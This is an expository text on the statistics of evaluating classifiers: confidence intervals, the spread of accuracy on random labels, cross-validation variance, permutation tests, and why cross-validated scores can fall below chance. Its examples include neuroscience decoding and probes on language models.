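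Many researchers instead calculate a 95% interval as the observed accuracy plus or minus about two standard errors, which assumes that the score follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated results with known true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 items, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely when a classifier gets 20 out of 20 right, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

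Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which accounts for the standard error changing with the true accuracy. For 20 correct out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Even a good method gives a wide interval when the test set is small. For 7 correct out of 10, Baygin and colleagues give an exact 95% interval from 35% to 93%.

### Decoding brain signals from noise

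Neuroscientists often train classifiers to predict from a brain recording what a person saw or did. Recording sessions are expensive, so they may have fewer than 100 examples. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, argue that many such studies compared their classifiers' accuracy with 50% without considering how few examples they had.

In one study, researchers generated 100 data sets of pure noise, split each at random into two or four classes, and trained three common types of classifier. They varied the number of examples from 24 to 500 and scored the classifiers by cross-validation. With small samples, all three types reached accuracies of 70% or more on some two-class data sets and 50% on some four-class data sets, where chance is 25%.

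The binomial distribution predicts scores of this size. With 24 coin-flip labels, a classifier gets 17 or more right (at least 71%) about 3.2% of the time, so 100 noise data sets should give around three such results. No classifier found a pattern that extended to new examples, but a researcher with only one of the high-scoring data sets would not know that its score was due to chance.

Combrisson and Jerbi then repeated the test on real brain recordings from four people in a magnetic scanner (MEG) and four epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. They used only the period before each stimulus, when the brain could not yet have responded. Small samples again produced accuracies well above chance, so the effect isn't limited to computer-generated noise.

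They describe 50% as a chance level that holds only for infinite samples. This is misleading for a held-out set, where the average score on coin-flip labels is 50% at any sample size and only the spread depends on the number of examples. They are still right to recommend calculating the score that noise would rarely exceed and comparing the result with it.

One table of significance thresholds for two classes at the 5% level lists accuracies of 70% for 20 examples, 58% for 100 and 53.6% for 500. Its caption calls these the minimum rates for significance, but a score has to exceed them. With 100 examples, 58 correct answers is not enough, because random guessing gets at least that many right 6.7% of the time. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* applies the thresholds correctly, requiring an accuracy above 56% from a participant with 200 trials.

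The thresholds are exact for a single untouched held-out set with independent items. Combrisson and Jerbi applied them to cross-validated scores, for which they are only approximate, and suggested a permutation test as an alternative.

### When a chance-level score hides a signal

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding from a score near 50% that there is nothing to learn. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 55%. On 100 held-out items, it averages 55 correct answers but needs 59 to pass the 5% test, so it passes only about 24% of the time. This probability of detecting a real effect is called the power of the test.

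| Held-out items | Correct answers needed | Power if true accuracy is 55% | Power if true accuracy is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 6% | 42% |
| 40 | 26 | 13% | 81% |
| 100 | 59 | 24% | 99% |
| 200 | 113 | 36% | over 99% |
| 500 | 269 | 72% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 93% | over 99% |

With 20 items, even a classifier that is right 70% of the time fails the test for above-chance accuracy more often than not. Detecting a true accuracy of 55% with 80% power takes about 620 items. We know in advance that coin-flip labels contain no signal, but for real labels, a failed test on 100 items is weak evidence that there is none.

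A confidence interval shows the uncertainty more clearly than a verdict of "not significant". If a classifier gets 51 out of 100 examples right, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy runs from 41% to 61%. This result rules out a strong signal, but the true accuracy could still be high enough to be useful in some applications.

Similar calculations apply when the reference isn't chance. *KinyaMed* (2026) calculates that it takes 710 test items to show that a classifier's accuracy is above 82% if the true value is 86%, using a two-sided 95% interval and 80% power. This is a minimum because the test items were variations on a small number of seed phrases. A classifier tends to get variations on the same phrase right or wrong together, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of phrases than to the number of items.

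### Shuffled labels on 13 language models

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) used random labels as a control in *Knowing Before Answering*. They trained linear probes on a language model's activations to classify the documents it had been given as sufficient to answer a question, insufficient, or contradictory. For each of 2,391 questions, they built three sets of five documents, one for each category. They held out 20% of the questions for testing, which gave 1,435 test items.

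On the real labels, the probes for 13 language models had accuracies between 69% and 91%. When Huq and colleagues shuffled the labels and retrained the probes, the average accuracy fell to 33.2%. Chance accuracy is one third for three equally common classes. The averages for individual models ranged from 32.6% to 34.1%.

The spread is also close to what the binomial distribution predicts. With 1,435 independent items and a true accuracy of one third, the standard error is √((1/3 × 2/3)/1,435), or 0.012. Huq and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.013 for the shuffled-label scores. The highest model average, 0.341, is less than one standard error above chance, while the lowest accuracy on real labels is almost 30 standard errors above it.

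A control like this can shuffle both the training and test labels, or leave the test labels real. If the classes are equally common and the training method treats them alike, the expected score is the same in both cases, but the spread of scores may differ. Suppose the oaks and beeches form two tight, well-separated clusters, and the botanist trains a simple classifier on labels chosen by coin flips. It may label one whole cluster "oak" and the other "beech". Scored against the real species of new leaves, it would then be almost always right or almost always wrong. Its accuracy would still average one half over many sets of coin flips, but a single run could look like a success. Scoring against freshly shuffled test labels avoids this, as does repeating the control many times.

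Huq and colleagues take the drop to chance as evidence that the probes depend on meaningful labels and aren't simply separating arbitrary classes. But the held-out accuracy on the real labels had already ruled out the second possibility, since a probe that had only memorised arbitrary training labels would score about one third on new questions. The control is more useful as a check on the pipeline. An accuracy of 45% with shuffled labels would have meant that some information about the test labels had reached the probes, and the scores on the real labels would be suspect too.

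## Cross-validation and the permutation test

A small data set has few items to spare for testing. If the botanist holds out 30 of the 100 leaves, the accuracy on coin-flip labels has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and the classifier has only 70 leaves to learn from. Cross-validation produces a test result for every leaf and still fits each classifier to most of the data. But the score is harder to interpret, because it comes from several classifiers with overlapping training data.

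### Five folds of 20 leaves

With five folds, the procedure is:

1. Put the 100 leaves in random order and divide them into five folds of 20.
2. Set the first fold aside and fit a classifier to the other 80 leaves.
3. Use that classifier to predict the labels of the 20 leaves set aside. Record a 1 for each mistake and a 0 for each correct answer.
4. Do the same for the other four folds, fitting a new classifier from scratch each time.
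5. Average the 100 recorded numbers to get the cross-validated error.

K-fold cross-validation on n items takes K fits, each on n(K − 1)/K items. Many researchers use stratified folds, which keep the share of each class about the same in every fold.

Leave-one-out is the extreme case, with as many folds as items. The botanist fits 100 classifiers, each to 99 leaves, and tests each on the leaf left out. This loses almost no training data, but the extra fits don't make the score more precise. Mukherjee, Golland and Panchenko (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, call leave-one-out estimates extremely noisy and always test on at least ten examples at a time. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, got slightly smaller errors than with leave-one-out by holding out a random 20% of the data and repeating this 50 times. On balanced random labels, leave-one-out can also push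 scores below chance.

### Which error cross-validation estimates

After cross-validating, the botanist normally discards the five classifiers, each fitted to 80 leaves, and fits a final one to all 100. Cross-validation tests the discarded classifiers but not the final one.

Cross-validated error is usually a little too high, because a classifier fitted to 80 leaves usually makes slightly more mistakes than one fitted to all 100. Using more folds reduces this bias, because each classifier is then fitted to more of the data. There is no such bias when the labels are independent coin flips, since training on more leaves doesn't help a classifier predict new flips.

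The other, less obvious consequence is that, at least in linear regression, cross-validation estimates the true error of the model fitted to one particular data set less well than it estimates the average true error over all data sets of the same size from the same source. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show this in *Cross-validation*. The error of the particular model matters to someone about to use it, and the average matters to someone comparing methods.

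Their proof covers models fitted by least squares to data with a linear pattern and normally distributed noise. The true error of such a model depends on the data only through the fitted weights. The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the differences between the observed outcomes and the fitted values. Once the inputs are fixed, the weights and residuals are statistically independent, so the cross-validated error contains no information about whether this particular model is better or worse than average.

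Bates and colleagues illustrate the result with two data sets that have the same inputs but different noise in the outcomes. A researcher who wants the true error of the model fitted to the first could cross-validate on the second instead and get an equally good estimate. Bates and colleagues prove similar results for other common methods, including a single held-out split followed by refitting on all the data.

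The theorem doesn't cover classifiers, though earlier studies had found that cross-validated scores are only weakly correlated with the final model's error. The distinction matters less when there are far more items than weights, because models fitted to different data sets then have nearly the same true error. It doesn't matter at all for coin-flip labels, because every classifier has a true error of one half. For random labels, the main difficulty is judging how far a cross-validated score can differ from one half by chance.

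### Why the usual standard error is too small

The 100 zeros and ones that the botanist gets from cross-validation are not independent, as the standard-error formula for a held-out set of 100 leaves assumes they are. The same classifier labels every leaf in a fold, so an unlucky fit affects all of those results. Leaves in different folds get different classifiers, but any two of these classifiers share 60 of their 80 training leaves. Each leaf also helped to fit the classifiers that label the leaves in other folds.

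Three numbers describe this dependence. Let a₁ be the variance of a single result, a₂ the covariance of two results from the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two results from different folds. A covariance is positive if mistakes tend to occur together. The variance of the cross-validated error is then

a₁/n + a₂ × (n/K − 1)/n + a₃ × (n − n/K)/n

The usual formula keeps only the first term. For coin-flip labels and 100 leaves, a₁ is 0.25 and the first term is 0.0025, which gives a standard error of 5 points. If a₂ and a₃ are both 0.004, the correlation between any two results is only 1.6%. But with five folds, the other two terms then add 0.00396, and the standard error rises to 8 points. Such a weak correlation matters because it applies to all 4,950 pairs of leaves.

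Bates and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation with 90 items and 1,000 measurements per item, four of which were related to the label. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.65. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no calculation on the results of a single run gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every possible source of data. We can see the problem by trying to estimate a₂ and a₃ from the data. Let μ be the expected error. The average of the squared results estimates a₁ + μ². The average product of pairs from the same fold estimates a₂ + μ², and the average product of pairs from different folds estimates a₃ + μ². When we put these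 three averages into the formula above, we get an estimate of the variance plus μ².

To finish, we need to subtract μ², which we don't know. If we use the square of the observed average error instead, the answer is always exactly zero. With a single run, we can't distinguish a fluctuation shared by all the folds from a different value of μ.

The theorem rules out only a universal unbiased estimate, so an approximate one can still be useful. Bates and colleagues repeat cross-validation inside many subsets of the data and compare each result with the error on the items left out. In many of their examples, the resulting intervals had roughly the right coverage, but the method required many more model fits.

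### Ten points either way at 100 samples

Varoquaux measured how large the errors in cross-validated accuracy are in practice. In one simulation, he drew two classes of points from overlapping normal distributions, spaced so that a linear classifier would be right 75% of the time. He then compared the cross-validated accuracy with the accuracy on 10,000 new points. He also collected results from real brain-imaging data and summarised both sources as rough error bounds.

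| Number of samples | Cross-validated accuracy | Independent held-out items, true accuracy 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points | −15 to +12 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±7 points |
| 300 | ±6 points | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±2 points |

The bounds run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so about one score in ten falls outside them. The last column is calculated from the binomial distribution, which Varoquaux treats as a best case because it ignores variation from fitting the classifier. His bounds also assume fairly favourable conditions, and he warns that they may be much wider if the samples are correlated or the classifier is unstable. The median sample size across the 642 brain-imaging studies he counted was 89.

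Many papers calculate error bars for a cross-validated score from its variation across folds. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars calculated this way were at best about 70% as wide as they should have been. The scores may be similar across folds and still all be too high.

He also tested real brain scans of a person looking at faces and places. He swapped the two labels in every second session, so that the expected accuracy was 50%, and then ran almost 50 standard analysis pipelines. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest score was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. Scans within a session resemble each other, so a hundred of them may contain much less information than a hundred independent samples.

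### The permutation test

Although the botanist can't calculate the variance of a cross-validated score from one run, it is easy to find out what scores random labels produce. Shuffling the labels creates a new data set with the same leaves and no real pattern, and the botanist can do this as often as computing time allows. The permutation test uses these shuffled data sets as follows:

1. Run the entire pipeline on the real labels and record the score.
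2. Shuffle the labels among the items.
3. Run the entire pipeline again on the shuffled labels, including any feature selection, tuning and cross-validation, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

Suppose the real cross-validated accuracy is 62%, and 6 of 200 shuffles reach 62% or more. Then p = 7/201, or 3.5%, so the result passes a test at the 5% level.

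This works because, if the labels have nothing to do with the leaves, the real order of the labels is one more shuffle. The real score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 201 scores. The chance that it is in the top ten is 10/201, just under 5%, and ties can only make the test more cautious. This argument doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve or that the folds are independent. The shuffled scores come from the same overlapping training sets as the real one, so their spread already includes the covariances that the usual formula ignores.

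The permutation test requires every order of the labels to have been equally likely. If the botanist flipped one coin per tree, all the leaves from a tree would share a label. Shuffling the labels of individual leaves would break up these groups and produce scores that vary too little.

Adding 1 to both b and B counts the real labelling as one of the possible orders and prevents a p-value of zero. Mukherjee and colleagues use b/B, and for one comparison of tumour and normal tissue they report p < 10⁻⁶ from 10,000 shuffles. With the added 1, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/10,001, or about 10⁻⁴.

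The number of shuffles also limits the precision of the p-value. If the exact p-value is 5%, an estimate from 200 shuffles has a standard error of 1.5 points, so it could easily come out at 3% or 7%. With 10,000 shuffles, the standard error falls to 0.2 points. Running a slow pipeline thousands of times takes a lot of computing time, which may be one reason the test is not more common. Varoquaux estimated from a literature search that only about 15% of studies decoding functional MRI scans used permutations.

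### What a small p-value shows

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the null hypothesis in two ways. The first is that the inputs and labels are independent, so oak leaves and beech leaves have the same distribution of measurements. The second is that the type of classifier in use can't reliably learn to predict the labels. The shuffled data sets correspond to the first description, because shuffling removes every link between leaves and labels. Failing to reject the null hypothesis means something closer to the second. If the real score falls in the middle of the shuffled scores, this pipeline found no pattern in this amount of data, but another classifier or a larger sample might still find one.

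Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, add a test of a different null hypothesis, which is that the measurements are independent of each other within each class. The botanist would leave the labels in place and shuffle each measurement, such as length or width, separately among the oaks and then among the beeches. If the classifier scores as high on the shuffled data as on the original, there is no evidence that it uses combinations of measurements, such as the ratio of length to width.

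A small p-value doesn't mean that the accuracy is high or that the estimate of it is precise. Mukherjee and colleagues trained classifiers to separate 50 people with Alzheimer's disease from 50 healthy people, using over 300,000 measurements of the thickness of the brain's outer layer. With 50 people for training, they varied the number of test examples in each split:

| Test examples per split | Error | p-value |
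|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 29% | 0.08 |
| 40 | 29% | 0.03 |

The classifiers were about equally good in all three cases. The p-value fell because a classifier trained on shuffled labels is less likely to do well by luck on 40 people than on 10.

This also means the best split for accuracy may not be the best split for significance. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested on everyone left out of training, the p-value first fell as the training set grew, because the classifiers improved. It reached a minimum of 0.02 with 50 people in the training set, then rose because too few were left for testing.

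The permutation test solves the variance problem only for random labels. The scores from shuffled labels show how much the accuracy varies when there is nothing to learn, but the accuracy may vary by a different amount when there is a real pattern. A researcher can therefore use the test to reject chance as an explanation, but can't use those scores to calculate a confidence interval for the true accuracy.

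### The Llama probe

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) used cross-validation and a permutation test on a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. He gave it 100 prompts that conflicted mildly with the values such models usually learn, for example requests for the wrong tone in an ordinary situation. A panel of other models classified 42 of the responses as requests for clarification and the other 58 as something else, usually answers. He wanted to know whether the model's activations before it began its response showed which kind it would give.

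For each prompt, he recorded 8,192 activation values at the last position before the response, in every fourth layer of the network. Because a linear probe this large can fit any labels for 100 prompts, he scored it by stratified five-fold cross-validation, fitting each probe to about 80 prompts and testing it on about 20. He penalized large weights and chose the strength of the penalty by nested cross-validation within the training folds. He then shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure 200 times for each layer.

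The score was balanced accuracy, so chance was 0.5. The score rose from 0.63 in layer 0 to 0.74 in layer 20, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. From layer 16 on, the score with the real labels was higher than all 200 scores with shuffled labels, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

That is the lowest p-value that 200 shuffles can give, so it understates the evidence. For independent guesses on classes of 42 and 58 items, balanced accuracy has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, which puts the peak of 0.87 about seven standard deviations above chance. Even if overlapping folds make the true spread much larger, noise is not a plausible explanation.

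The layer 0 score of 0.63 is also more than two and a half of these standard deviations above chance, but Jalal-Kamali reports that the real score exceeded the shuffled ones only from layer 4 on. This suggests that cross-validated scores on shuffled labels varied more than independent guesses would.

He also ran a separate test for each of about 20 layers. Multiplying the smallest possible p-value by 20 to correct for this gives about 0.10, which would no longer pass at the 5% level. This correction is too strict because neighbouring layers contain similar information. A better method would be to use each shuffle of the labels for all layers, record the highest score in any layer, and compare the real peak with these maxima. The real peak would almost certainly still pass because it is so high.

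The exact height of the peak is much less certain. According to Varoquaux, a cross-validated score from 100 samples can easily be off by 10 points, so the differences between 0.83 and 0.87 on the plateau are too small to show which layer is best.

Rejecting the null hypothesis also doesn't show what the probe detected. Some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and a probe could predict requests for clarification from that alone. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with the prompts as well as with anything specific to Llama 70B, so the permutation test can't separate the two. To separate them, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not written any of the responses. That probe reached 0.72, so a good part of the signal probably comes from the prompts. He notes that some of the remaining 14 points may also come from the larger model representing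 the same prompts in more detail.

His strongest evidence that the activations matter comes from changing them. Using half of the prompts, he calculated the average difference in activations between the two groups, then added or subtracted it while the model responded to the other half. The model asked for clarification 40% of the time without any change, 0% with the largest change one way, and 86% with the largest change the other way. Removing the direction of this difference from the activations cut the number of requests for clarification from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when he swapped the two halves. Removing a random direction made almost no difference.

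### A permutation test that left out a step

Step 3 of the permutation test is to rerun the entire pipeline, and leaving out even one part of it can make a result look significant when it isn't. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, found such an error in his own method for detecting contamination, which is when a language model's training data include questions from a benchmark later used to test it.

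His method trains probes to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions the model has not seen. If the model represents familiar text differently, the probes should separate the two sets. But they can also use any other difference between the sets, such as topic or style. On one popular collection of older and newer Wikipedia text, a classifier without access to the model distinguished the two with about 86% accuracy.

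Braun therefore subtracts a baseline. He splits part of the reference set into two groups that differ in a surface feature of the text, and measures how well probes separate them in each layer. The model has seen neither group, so this shows how accuracy varies across layers without memorisation. His final score is a weighted sum, over the layers, of the real accuracy minus the baseline accuracy.

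To test this score, Braun shuffled the labels "suspect" and "reference" and refitted the probes each time. Refitting matters because, in simulations without contamination, a simpler method that resampled the questions but kept the fitted probes gave false positives up to 8.7% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Shuffling and refitting gave them 2.0% to 2.5% of the time. To make refitting fast, he used ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so each shuffle takes one multiplication. On a data set with 1,000 questions on each side, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds instead of a projected 1.9 hours.

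But the shuffles did not include the baseline. Braun estimated it from one random split of the reference questions and treated it as a known number. If that split happened to give a low baseline, the corrected score would be too high, and the shuffled scores would not reflect this source of error.

Braun discovered the problem on a model that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. They had added randomly selected questions from a benchmark to its training data, either 7 or 50 times each, and left out the rest. Braun ran four tests, and one gave p = 0.0075. He then re-estimated the baseline with eight different random splits. In all four tests, the baseline varied more than the shuffled scores did. To account for this, he added random noise of the same size to the shuffled scores and recalculated the p-values.

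| Copies of each question in training | Text given to the model | Baseline's standard deviation, relative to that of the shuffled scores | p with fixed baseline | p with baseline variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | full record | 1.30 | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | question only | 1.56 | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | full record | 1.31 | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | question only | 1.30 | 0.909 | 0.803 |

A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer for the third row. On a bell curve, p = 0.0075 corresponds to a score 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The variances of independent quantities add, so including the baseline makes the standard deviation √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times as large. The same score is then 1.47 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a p-value of about 0.07.

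There were other reasons to doubt the result. The model trained on 50 copies of each question should have given a stronger signal than the one trained on 7, but it didn't. The 7-copy model's score changed sign when Braun gave it only the question instead of the full record. Without the baseline correction, the result was not significant.

Braun's earlier simulations had not revealed the error because they made the baseline unrealistically easy to estimate. He had split the simulated reference items by a feature closely tied to the one that made them differ. For real text, nobody knows which feature that is, so the split is closer to arbitrary and the baseline varies more. When he made the feature used for the split less informative, the baseline's standard deviation rose about twentyfold.

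The corrected p-value of 0.0745 may still be too low. Adding independent noise assumes that errors in the baseline are unrelated to errors in the rest of the score, but Braun notes that both calculations use some of the same reference questions. He suggests a nested resampling scheme that estimates the baseline's contribution directly, which would take more computing time.

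## Why cross-validated scores on noise can fall below chance

Some pipelines score well below 50% in cross-validation on coin-flip labels, and a few score 0%, even though every classifier has a true accuracy of 50% on such labels. This happens because the test fold is the rest of a fixed data set, not a fresh sample, so a label that is overrepresented in the training set is underrepresented in the test fold. Suppose 100 leaves are randomly labelled, 50 as oak and 50 as beech. If 42 of the oak labels fall among the 80 training leaves, the test fold has 8 oaks and 12 beeches, and a classifier that learned to favour oak will do worse than chance on it.

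### Kohavi's majority classifier

*A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (Kohavi, 1995) gives an extreme example. A majority classifier ignores the measurements and always predicts the most common label in its training set. With 50 oak leaves and 50 beech leaves, holding out one oak leaf gives a training set of 49 oaks and 50 beeches, so the classifier wrongly predicts "beech". Holding out a beech leaf makes it wrongly predict "oak". Its leave-one-out accuracy is therefore 0%, although it would classify half of all new leaves correctly.

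Kohavi found the same result for the well-known iris dataset, which has 50 flowers from each of three species, so chance accuracy is 33.3%. Every fold has 0% accuracy, so the standard deviation across folds is also zero and the estimate looks perfectly stable.

When the labels are random, no algorithm can do better on average than the majority classifier. Many algorithms make nearly the same predictions as it does when they find no useful pattern in the measurements.

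Larger test sets reduce the problem but don't remove it. Kohavi also repeatedly split the irises into two thirds for training and one third for testing. Unless all three species are tied, the most common one in the training set always makes up less than a third of the test set, so the majority classifier's expected accuracy is about 27.7%, still well below the 33.3% expected by chance.

These scores are consistent with the earlier proof that held-out accuracy averages one half. The proof applies only when the test label is independent of the classifier, and fixed class counts break that independence. If each leaf's label is a separate coin flip, the proof holds for each fold. About 8% of such data sets have exactly 50 heads, and the majority classifier scores 0% on them. On all the others, it predicts the same label in every fold and scores above 50%, with an average of 54.3%. The average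 over all data sets is exactly 50%.

Data sets with equal label counts always fall into the unlucky 8%, and shuffling the labels doesn't change the counts. Researchers often balance data sets on purpose so that the chance level is 50%.

How far the score falls depends on the classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of one other leaf, and 49 of the other 99 leaves share the left-out leaf's label, so it averages 49.5% on shuffled labels. The majority classifier is wrong every time, because the remaining 50 leaves have the opposite label and form the majority.

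### A shift of 1/(N − 1)

Code the labels as 0 and 1, and let μ be their average over all N items. If we leave out item j, the average of the remaining labels is

(μN − yⱼ)/(N − 1)

If one label is left out of N labels with mean μ, the average of the remaining training labels is (μN − 1)/(N − 1) when the left-out label is 1, and μN/(N − 1) when it is 0. The training average is therefore lower by 1/(N − 1) when the left-out label is 1. For example, if 50 of 100 leaves are labelled heads, and heads counts as 1, the training average is 49/99, or about 0.495, when a heads leaf is left out, and 50/99, or about 0.505, when a tails leaf is left out. Anyone who knows μ and N can work out the left-out label from the training average.

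*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes a dummy model that ignores the measurements and outputs the negative of the average training label. That average is lower when the held-out item has label 1 than when it has label 0. Every item with label 1 therefore gets a higher score than every item with label 0, and the leave-one-out AUC is 1.0 on any data set. A model that outputs the average itself has an AUC of 0.

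Real classifiers usually behave more like the second model. In *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018) write a classifier's score as g(i) + c, where g(i) depends on the item and c is a constant, such as the intercept of a linear model. The constant doesn't affect the ranking when one classifier scores all the items. But in leave-one-out, a different classifier scores each item, and c tends to be lower for the items with label 1. If g(i) is mostly noise and varies little, the constant determines the ranking.

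Austin and colleagues tested several common models on data sets in which the labels and all 20 measurements were random. Most of the data sets had at least 250 items, and the share of positive labels ranged from 10% to 90%.

| Model | Average leave-one-out AUC on random data |
|---|---|
| Negative of the training average | 1.00 |
| Training average | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0.23 |
| Random forest | 0.48 |
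| Five nearest neighbours | 0.48 |

Logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, did worst because its predictions stayed closest to the training average. Regularisation pulls them closer still. The AUC was 0 with strong regularisation and 0.48 with the weakest setting.

AUC is more prone than accuracy to fall below chance because it always compares an item labelled 1 with an item labelled 0. Suppose leaf 17 is heads and leaf 30 is tails. The classifiers that score them share 98 training leaves, but the one for leaf 17 was also trained on leaf 30, and the one for leaf 30 was also trained on leaf 17. The heads leaf is therefore scored by the classifier trained on one more tails leaf. This is true for every such pair, whatever the class counts, so the average AUC can fall below chance even when the labels are independent coin flips, which keep the average accuracy at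 chance.

Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, had already found this difference in simulations with 30 items and ten folds. On random data, accuracy fell clearly below chance only when the classes were nearly equal in size. AUC fell below 0.5 at every class balance they tried, and could be under 0.3.

Larger folds bring the score closer to chance, but slowly. When Austin and colleagues left out four items at a time, their dummy model still had an AUC of 0.76 with equal classes and 0.88 when one class made up 10% of the data. Even with 100 items left out, its AUC averaged 0.55.

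The bias also affects real data when the signal is weak. Austin and colleagues took 49 public data sets, reduced each to 50 examples, and fitted logistic regression. The median AUC was 0.74 with leave-one-out and 0.81 with a corrected version that keeps class proportions constant across training sets. Some data sets had a leave-one-out AUC of 0, but none fell below 0.4 with the correction. In four analyses from published medical studies, where the models predicted better, the correction raised AUC by only about 0.005 to 0.02.

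The bias is worse for strongly regularised models, so it can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. Austin and colleagues tried 13 regularisation strengths for predicting which melanoma patients would have side effects from immunotherapy. Weak regularisation scored best under leave-one-out, with an AUC of 0.817. Under the corrected version, much stronger regularisation scored best, with an AUC of 0.845.

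### Pooled predictions and stacking

With more than one item per fold, there are two ways to calculate the AUC: pool the predictions from all folds and rank them together, or calculate an AUC within each fold and average the results.

Parker and colleagues found low AUCs on random data when they pooled predictions across folds. The AUC averaged 0.5 when they calculated it within each fold instead. One classifier scores every item in a fold, so its constant shifts all the scores equally and can't affect their ranking.

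Few researchers would mistake an AUC well below 0.5 for a discovery. The danger is greater in stacking, where a second model takes the predictions of one or more first models as its inputs. Practitioners usually train the second model on cross-validated predictions, because a first model's predictions for its own training items would look too good. Perlich and Świrszcz showed in *On Cross-Validation and Stacking* (2010) that, on random labels, these cross-validated predictions tend to rank the items backwards. The second model is trained on the same labels, so it learns to give the predictions a negative weight. This reverses the ranking and turns an AUC of 0.3, for example, into 0.7.

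A second model trained on the first model's held-out predictions can appear to do much better than chance. Suppose that, in leave-one-out, the first model predicts the fraction of heads among the other 99 leaves, which is 0.495 for every heads leaf and 0.505 for every tails leaf. The second model can then get all 100 leaves right by learning to answer heads if its input is below 0.5.

Cross-validating the second model doesn't expose the problem. Its rule also works on held-out leaves, because the first model's prediction for each leaf already depends on that leaf's label. For new leaves, the first model is fitted to all 100 old ones and outputs 0.5 every time, so the second model gives them all the same prediction.

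Repeating the cross-validation with different random folds and averaging each leaf's predictions makes this worse. The effects of particular splits average out, but a leaf's own label is missing from the training set every time the leaf is tested. For a model that outputs the training average, the averaged prediction approaches (μN − yⱼ)/(N − 1), the same value as in leave-one-out. The ranking is then almost perfectly reversed, which the second model can correct.

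### When something other than the labels is balanced

Equal class counts can make the training and test sets disagree, and so can balancing some other feature against the labels.

*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes a brain-imaging experiment with two conditions, A and B, each presented once in each of four runs. A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two, to keep presentation order from affecting the comparison. Suppose the conditions have no effect on the brain, but the measurement is always 10 for the first condition in a run and 20 for the second.

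| Run | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 |

Across all four runs, A and B have the same average of 15, so an ordinary t-test correctly finds no difference. If we leave out run 1 and train on the other three, 10 belongs to B twice and to A once, while 20 belongs to A twice and to B once. The classifier learns that 10 means B and 20 means A, and gets both items in run 1 wrong. The same happens in every other fold, so accuracy is 0%. The classes are balanced in every training and test set, so unequal class counts can't be the cause.

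Görgen and colleagues note that adding more runs or participants does not solve the problem. They recommend running the same pipeline on each design variable by itself. A t-test on presentation order would show no problem here, but a classifier cross-validated on it would score 0% and reveal the mismatch.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, found a similar problem with probes on the language model LLaMA-2-13B. He used about 1,500 true and false statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", and about as many negated versions. As a control, he shuffled the model's weights, which should destroy anything it had learned about geography. He trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. Some probes had accuracies below 50%.

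A reader asked how a probe could score below chance, since one that finds nothing should at worst guess the more common class. In the discussion that followed, participants traced the low score to how topics were balanced. Negating a true statement makes it false, so the statements that mention India are half true and half false in the full data set. If a random split puts more of the true ones in the training set, more of the false ones are left for testing. With 5,120 activation values and only about 2,400 training statements, the probe could easily learn an accidental link between a country's name and the label, which would then mislead it on the test statements.

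This effect can be strong. Suppose there are ten statements about India, five true and five false, and eight of them are in the training set. A probe that gives every statement about India the label more common among those eight would average 28% accuracy on the other two. With 100 such statements and 80 in the training set, it would average about 42%. Most probes would also pick up other patterns, so their scores would usually be closer to 50%.

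Balance can also arise by chance. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, show that cross-validated accuracies from small samples with weak effects have a skewed distribution and can be far below chance. Let d be the difference between the average measurement in one class and the average in the other. With K equal folds and balanced classes,

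d in the full data = [(K − 1) × d in training + d in testing]/K

If the two classes happen to have the same average in the full data, the difference between their averages in the test fold is −(K − 1) times the difference in the training set, so it has the opposite sign. A classifier that learns which class tends to have higher values will get the direction wrong on the test fold.

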